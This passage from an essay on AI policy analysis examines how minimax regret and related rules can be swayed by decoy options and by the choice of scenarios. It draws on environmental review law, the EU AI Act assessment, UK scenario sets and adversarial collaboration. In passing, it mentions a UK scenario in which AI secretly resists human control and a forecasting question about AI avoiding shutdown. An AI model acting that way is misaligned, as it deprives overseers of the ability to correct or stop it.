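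A decoy option with an extreme payoff affects a median much less than it affects a maximum. For example, raising the crash programme's Benign payoff from 170 to 1,700 would not change the median. Anderson and Zachary's proof therefore fails for median regret. It shows that, under minimax regret, adding one option can give the win to any option that is best in some scenario.

They also suggest dividing the scenarios into core ones and extreme variants, and limiting how much probability each variant can have. Suppose Rival is a variant of Benign, Late Hazard is a variant of Hazard, and neither variant can have a higher probability than its core scenario. Each option's score is then its highest expected regret under any probabilities within those limits. Staged has a regret of 30 in Benign and 76 in Rival. Rival can have at most half of the two scenarios' combined probability, so together they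 contribute at most (30 + 76) ÷ 2 = 53 to Staged's score, instead of 76.

The table applies all three rules to the sixteen cells, with the scenario sets in the same order as before.

| Menu | Minimax regret | Median regret | Core scenarios with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three options | Staged, Accelerate, Restrict, Staged | Staged in all four | Staged in all four |
| Plus the crash programme | Accelerate in all four | Staged, Accelerate, Staged, Accelerate | Accelerate in all four |
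| Plus the treaty | Restrict in all four | Staged and Restrict tie in two, then Restrict in two | Restrict in all four |
| Plus both | Staged in all four | Staged in all four | Staged in all four |

Limiting the extreme scenarios stops either side from winning just by adding a future, but it does nothing about decoys. Median regret resists some decoys and some added futures. Neither rule gives the same verdict in every cell, so an analyst who adopted either would still need to publish the grid.

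Median regret also creates a new weakness. Staged does well under it partly because its payoff is the middle of the original three in every scenario, so it scores 0 whatever the size of the payoffs. An advocate could exploit this by proposing a more extreme option on each side of a favoured policy. An advocate of restriction could also list two more versions of Restrict under other names, which would make Restrict's payoff the median in both Benign and Hazard. Restrict's score would then fall to 0, against 30 for Staged, and it would win.

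Median regret can still depend on a project that nobody builds. In Anderson and Zachary's example of three projects whose costs simply add up, the rule recommends building none of them. When the third project is unavailable, it recommends building the other two.

When the argument is about futures, core scenarios are the more promising change. Anderson and Zachary call them an attractive compromise because the result depends on more scenarios, not just a handful of extreme ones. But someone has to decide which futures are core, and if Rival is included, Accelerate wins again with the original three options. Setting the limits also requires judgments about probability, which users of minimax regret had hoped to avoid.

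Those judgments are at least easy to state and test. With the original three options and only Rival added, Accelerate overtakes Staged once the limit allows Rival to be about 6.7 times as likely as Benign. With only Late Hazard added, Restrict wins once the limit allows Late Hazard to be 6 times as likely as Hazard. People who can't agree on exact probabilities can still check whether they agree that those ratios are too high. National Grid used a similar check on its grid projects.

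Multiplying each regret by a weight is less satisfactory. With the original options and Rival added, Accelerate still wins when Rival has a weight of 0.95, but Staged wins at 0.9. Below about 0.39, Rival no longer affects Staged's score. Dent and colleagues saw the same pattern in British capacity planning, where an extreme case influences the result until its weight falls far enough, and then has no effect. They found no theory that explains what the weights mean.

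Dent and colleagues would rather use probabilities and vary them. They also want planners to vary the scenario set and the costs, because no model can include everything that might happen. Giving up minimax regret would remove the decoy problem, but planners would still need to test different lists of futures.

### Someone still has to choose the alternative lists

One objection to the grid is that whoever selects the rival lists can leave one out, just as an advocate can leave out a scenario. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty*, an earlier conference paper on the Colorado River, acknowledges that designing suitable scenarios is "itself deeply uncertain".

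A recent US government study of the same river shows how much choice remains even in a large, systematic analysis. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the 400 possible sequences of river flow that the agency uses to compare rules for operating reservoirs. The agency took 200 of them from three existing collections and used an algorithm to select 200 more that were as different as possible from those already on the list.

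Before the algorithm chose 150 of those from a collection of 5,600 based on climate models, the agency removed 996 very wet sequences. It considered such high flows dubious and did not want them to make the whole set wetter. The agency may well be right, but an algorithm that looks for unusual sequences would probably have picked some of the removed sequences. Under minimax regret, one very wet future could have decided the result.

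The agency published the cut-offs it used, so a critic who thinks the wet futures should be included can put them back and see whether the ranking changes. Critics can correct an omission from a grid in the same way, and they can add a rival list without first persuading anyone to delete the original. These corrections are possible only if critics have the payoffs and the time to use them, and they don't settle who should nominate the lists.

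### How large does the grid become?

Four disputed entries produce 2⁴ = 16 cells, because each can be included or left out. Ten produce 1,024, and twenty produce more than a million. Multiverse analysts face the same growth. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) points out that five decisions with four choices each make 1,024 universes.

The number of payoffs grows much more slowly than the number of cells. All sixteen cells above come from 20 estimates. If advocates added ten futures and ten options to the original two futures and three options, there would be about a million cells but only 12 × 13 = 156 payoffs to estimate. Estimating them is the hard part, and any analysis that took every proposal seriously would have to do it anyway. A computer can then work through the cells quickly.

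But nobody can read a million verdicts. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) presents algorithms that run a sample of the universes and estimate how much each decision affects the results. An analyst of AI policy could do the same and report, for example, that including the treaty changes the verdict in most comparisons while including a particular scenario almost never does. Readers could then concentrate on the few entries that affect the verdict most.

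Sampling can miss a reversal that needs an unusual combination of entries. The paper also notes that analysts may revise a multiverse after seeing the results, according to what then seems reasonable. Someone could use that freedom to remove inconvenient cells, so the published record should include the lists the analyst tried and dropped.

### Will readers take the majority verdict as proof?

Some readers will probably reduce the results to "Staged wins most often." Earlier experiments suggest that readers given several scenarios often settle on one, and this summary is easy to remember. An advocate whose policy wins in most cells also has an incentive to repeat it.

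Analysts can make this harder by stating each result with the conditions that produce it instead of publishing totals. For example, they can write, "If the treaty is not a real option and the crash programme is, Accelerate wins whichever futures are on the list, but by as little as 2 points." A minister who reads that sentence has to think about whether the treaty and the crash programme are real options, which a total such as "five out of sixteen" would not require.

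A grid is less convenient for a minister who wants a single recommendation, because it can leave three possible winners. But a single recommendation would hide how little separates the policies where the margins are as small as 2 points. If one policy wins in every cell the minister considers realistic, the grid gives a stronger reason to choose it than one table could.

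## Who should write the list, and do procedural rules help?

A grid can hold any number of rival lists, but somebody has to decide whose lists go into it. Governments already deal with similar problems. Some laws require officials to consider alternatives to their own plans, and some public bodies write scenarios for other departments to use. Researchers have tried having people who disagree design a study together and commit to the design before they see any results.

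### Alternatives in American environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before they approve it. In its 1978 regulations, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, called the comparison of alternatives the heart of the study. Agencies had to evaluate all reasonable alternatives, include the option of taking no action, and briefly explain why they had dropped any others.

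People who opposed a project could sue if the agency skipped this work, and some of them won. In 1972 a federal appeals court held that the Interior Department, which planned to lease seabed off Louisiana for oil drilling, should have discussed ending the limits on oil imports, even though it could not end them itself. In 1978 the Supreme Court limited this duty, saying that agencies had to consider feasible alternatives but not every alternative anyone could imagine.

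An agency can avoid the duty to compare alternatives by defining its goal narrowly. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring district. The Army Corps of Engineers described the purpose as supplying both from a single source, which ruled out using two separate sources before the comparison began. An appeals court rejected the Corps's study for that reason in 1997. A department that defined its goal as "winning the AI race" would rule out every slower option in the same way.

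The act does not require an agency to choose the best alternative. In 1989 the Supreme Court said the act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. The lawsuits therefore show that judges changed what agencies had to write, but they are much weaker evidence that agencies then chose differently. Opponents can also use the duty as a way to delay a project they would oppose regardless of the study's findings.

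Farber proposed borrowing another part of the regulations to analyse catastrophic risks, partly because agencies and courts already knew it. Agencies that lacked important information had to say so and summarise the credible evidence. They had to include unlikely catastrophes, provided the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture. This is a sensible test for which futures to list, although people would disagree about whether Late Hazard passes it.

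Much of this framework is no longer in force. In 2023 Congress wrote a narrower duty into the act, which requires agencies to consider a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose. If agencies consider taking no action, they must analyse any environmental harm that inaction would cause. In 2025 the council withdrew its regulations, including the passage that Farber had recommended. That year, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far a study should go and which alternatives are feasible. Agencies must still list alternatives, but they are now less likely to lose in court if the list is short.

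### The European Commission's options for the AI Act

The European Commission normally has to publish an impact assessment with a major proposal. In July 2020 it invited comments on four possible approaches to AI, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all applications, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). The full assessment in 2021 compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law on AI.

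| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for trustworthy AI |
| 2 | Write separate rules for each sector |
| 3 | Pass one law with binding duties mainly for high-risk AI |
| 3+ | Pass the same law and encourage voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
| 4 | Pass one law with binding duties for all AI |

The Commission preferred option 3+, which fell between a voluntary label and rules for all AI systems. Experiments on the compromise effect suggest that readers are drawn to middle options, though a careful regulator might have chosen this one anyway.

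Before the Commission adopts a proposal, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts, reviews the assessment. The board met on 16 December 2020 and rejected the first draft. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the draft did not contain a complete set of options or explain why officials had discarded some. It described each option's legal form but gave too little detail about its content. The board wanted officials to explain why they planned to ban four particular practices, and to consider alternatives to those bans, to the list of high-risk systems and to companies' obligations.

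The complaint about content was important because each of the five options bundled several policy choices. The Commission varied the options along five dimensions, such as the definition of AI and the method of enforcement, with three or four settings each. That allows 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. Most would make no sense, but the list had no option for a minister who wanted option 3 with one more ban.

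Officials submitted a new version on 23 February 2021, and the board approved it. The board noted substantial changes, including a clearer description of the options, and its main remaining complaint was about costs. Neither opinion reports that the preferred policy changed, so although the review improved the document, it may not have affected the decision.

Critics still found options missing. European Digital Rights and other campaign groups wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, and a way for people harmed by AI to seek redress. None of the five options had separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT then made those models one of the most disputed subjects in the negotiations. Before the EU adopted the act in 2024, the European Parliament and national governments added rules for them, as well as a right to complain.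 They had the power to amend the text, which the board does not have.

The assessment also could not have been used to calculate regret. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per application at the start, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It said the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, was impossible to quantify.

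A duty to consider alternative options does little to expand the list of futures. The Commission compared its options with a single baseline, in which violations of rights might grow, national laws would fragment the market and distrust would hold AI back. That may have been a fair forecast, but it was also an unattractive fallback, like the closed schools in Oregon. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), which routinely checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, describes a 2021 reform that brought strategic foresight into them. In principle, that could lead officials to test options against more than one future.

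The board is part of the Commission, so its independence has limits. But it published a rejection of one of the Commission's most prominent proposals, which gave critics a text they could quote.

### Scenarios from a public body and a think tank

Another approach is for a body that does not make the decision to write the scenarios and leave the options to others. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has done this twice. It drew up *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023 and replaced them with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025.

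| | UK, 2023 | UK, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uncertainties | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Method | Experts voted on a shortlist of 13 combinations | Officials and experts revised the earlier set | Staff sorted yes-or-no combinations, then took advice |
| Result | 5 scenarios | 5 scenarios | 5 scenarios with two endings each |
| Deliberate omissions | Largely favourable futures; UK policy | UK policy | Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse |
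| Likelihoods | None | None | None |

The British team began in 2023 with five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

The team wrote that it had "deliberately avoided" largely benign or favourable scenarios. It wanted to give policymakers problems to solve, and most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would require government action. Leaving out these scenarios was reasonable for a planning exercise, but it would be a serious gap in a regret table, where dropping Benign is enough to make Restrict win.

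The 2026 edition partly fills the gap with Augmented Growth, a future in which AI can do most remote work, many new jobs appear and systems are mostly secure. The Government Office for Science added it to balance risks and opportunities. But the same revision merged two older scenarios about very advanced AI into one called Take-Off, and lowered the safety score from 4 out of 5 to 1. Take-Off is now the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, and its AI secretly resists human control. The set therefore has no future in which AI is both that capable and safe. A policy of slowing down would probably have its largest regret in such a future. An annex compares the old scenarios with the new ones, so readers can find this change.

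The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold. That gives 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Staff then discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, so each such rule needs a good reason.

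One rule excluded scenarios that combine powerful open-weight models with no large-scale misuse. The centre explains that it left this combination out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. Leaving it out of a regret table would favour restrictions on open-weight models, since those restrictions do the most harm when the models are useful and nobody misuses them on a large scale.

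Another rule excluded scenarios that combined a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of its competitors, with a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. The centre assumed that these could not occur together. But its list of factors defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which taken literally includes no lead at all. The rule therefore also removed a future in which a Chinese developer was far ahead, which resembles the Rival scenario. The centre revised its scenarios considerably after this step, so the mistake may not have affected the final set.

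Some of those revisions came from outside advisers. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. After objections, the centre added a second ending in which the rivalry settles into a long standoff. This is direct evidence that consultation can change a list, although it does not show that anyone decided differently as a result.

The choice of advisers also affects which views a body hears. The centre excluded people with direct industry ties to keep its work independent of commercial interests. Its 20 advisers included Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who were writing *AI 2027* at about the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor were not among them. The British reviewers in 2026 included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised on both sets, so agreement between the sets is not fully independent evidence.

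### Why the British scenarios do not fit a regret table

The columns of a regret table have to describe complete alternatives, only one of which can happen. But the Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future may combine several or move from one to another. This could change a verdict, as in an invented example where a government can either put AI into critical public systems quickly or hold back.

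| Option | Payoff in Augmented Growth | Payoff in Take-Off | Payoff if growth turns into take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt quickly | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Hold back | 60 | 50 | 55 |

With the first two futures, quick adoption is the minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 20 against 30 for holding back. But if the government comes to rely on AI everywhere because several years pass safely, a later take-off does more damage than an early one. Adding that future raises the largest regret from quick adoption to 45, so holding back becomes the minimax-regret choice. With five scenarios, there are 20 such switches from one to another, and an analyst would have to decide which to include as columns.

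The scenarios also leave out any response by the British government. This is useful in one respect, because minimax regret requires futures that the decision maker does not control. The centre's scenarios are harder to use this way. In one of its endings, for example, the EU helps ban the open publication of large models and creates a supranational cyber police force, so European policy is already part of the future.

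But leaving out British policy also means the analyst has to supply every option and payoff. Comparing three options across the five scenarios would take 15 estimates, and the report contains none. Members of the electricity panel could argue about how many gigawatts a scenario added to the recommendation. With the AI scenarios, nobody can calculate how much a disputed scenario changes the recommendation until someone estimates the payoffs.

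The scenarios are also not fully separate from British policy, because one of the six uncertainties is how quickly Britain adopts AI, which the government can influence. The report suggests that officials ask whether their proposals make some scenarios more likely. This is a good question for planners, but using a regret table means assuming that they don't. The scenarios also include American policy, so a planner in Washington would have to rewrite them before using them.

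The clearest example of their use comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. It assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, dropping the two scenarios in which progress slows. The department reasoned that its question was how the health service would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. The recent pace of progress supports that assumption. But heavy spending on AI would have its largest regret if progress slowed, so the department removed the scenarios that most weaken the case for such spending.

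The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely, which shows demand for them but not that they changed any policy. The office hopes the new set will become a "shared baseline" across government, which would stop each department from inventing futures to suit its own plans. But any omission in the set would then affect every department, and anyone who wanted to influence policy would have a single list to target.

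### Letting opponents nominate the entries

People who disagree could each supply the futures and options that the others leave out. The nearest precedent is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with rival theories design a study together. For example, psychologists had long argued about whether conservatives hold more rigid beliefs than liberals. In *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested three rival hypotheses in two preregistered studies of 6,181 Americans and found that the answer depended on how they asked the question.

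Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. Few gave up their original theory, but many came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project and thought the results were better. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

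A similar project on AI produced even less agreement. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, for the study reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

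| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. The groups also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best questions, whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown, was likely to close only about 5 percent of the gap. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which mapped arguments about AI from a popular podcast, cites this kind of effort as an example of months of work that produced little convergence. It also finds that the disputes are mainly about causes and predictions, not morals.

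These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that debate will produce agreed probabilities, but less so for writing a list, because opponents can agree to include a future without agreeing on how likely it is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Each side should therefore write its own entries.

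People with opposing views on AI have also written together without changing their minds. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written jointly by contributors to both works, sets out what they agree on. The points of agreement include support for transparency and auditing, which suggests a few options that both sides might nominate.

A procedure for AI policy could have four steps:

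1. An organiser names the decision, the decision maker and the scale for measuring payoffs.
2. Each side nominates the same number of futures and options.
3. Everyone applies one feasibility standard. The decision maker must be able to carry out every option alone, and must not control any of the futures.
4. The organiser publishes the final lists, and only then do independent analysts estimate the payoffs.

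Even a standard applied equally to everyone can favour one side. In the worked example, the standard would remove the Flawless Treaty but keep the Perfect Crash Programme if the government could fund it, so Accelerate would win. Restriction depends on other countries more often than acceleration does, so this problem would probably recur.

One answer is to list the treaty as an offer, as with Plan A's deal, here with Staged as the fallback if other countries refuse. If they refuse in every listed future, the offer duplicates Staged and changes nothing. If the list includes a dangerous future in which they accept, the offer raises the other options' regrets there, as the treaty did. The two sides would then argue about whether other countries might accept, a factual question that both can answer with evidence.

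### Freezing the lists before anyone sees the result

Fixing the lists in advance would stop an analyst from adding Late Hazard because Staged had just won. Medical researchers have the most experience with this kind of rule, called preregistration. In a 2015 study of large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 had shown a significant benefit. Later researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of their 25 trials showed a significant benefit. Other things had also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments had to beat, but the fall is large enough to suggest that some earlier successes had depended on choosing the outcome afterwards.

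Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the published result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine reported their outcomes correctly. In total, researchers had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 others without saying so.

A regret table is also easier to game in advance than a medical trial. An advocate can guess the payoffs, run the calculation privately and nominate whatever wins, whereas a doctor cannot know the outcome before treating patients. Having independent analysts estimate the payoffs after the list is frozen makes this less reliable, though an advocate who knows the analysts' views could still guess well.

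Freezing the list completely would be a mistake in a field that changes as fast as AI. The IEA was right to add a case when the Strait of Hormuz crisis revealed a gap in its outlook. An organiser could allow dated additions after a major event and publish the verdict with and without them, so that readers could see whether the additions changed it.

None of this evidence comes from a government decision about AI. The forecasting project measured beliefs, and the medical studies measured what researchers reported. But nomination addresses missing entries most directly, because the people with the strongest reason to notice an omission can correct it themselves. A public body would be better placed to run the process than to write the whole list, and it could borrow from the European rules by publishing a reason for every entry it rejects.

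The organiser would still decide which sides to invite. In the forecasting project, the worried participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the work, and from the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. If the organiser invited only accelerationists and restrictionists, perhaps nobody would nominate the faster drug trials that Kapoor and colleagues want, or the policies of the political left, which has mostly stayed out of the debate. An open call for nominations, like the Commission's in 2020, would let people propose entries that neither side had thought of, although well-funded groups would still find it easier to respond.
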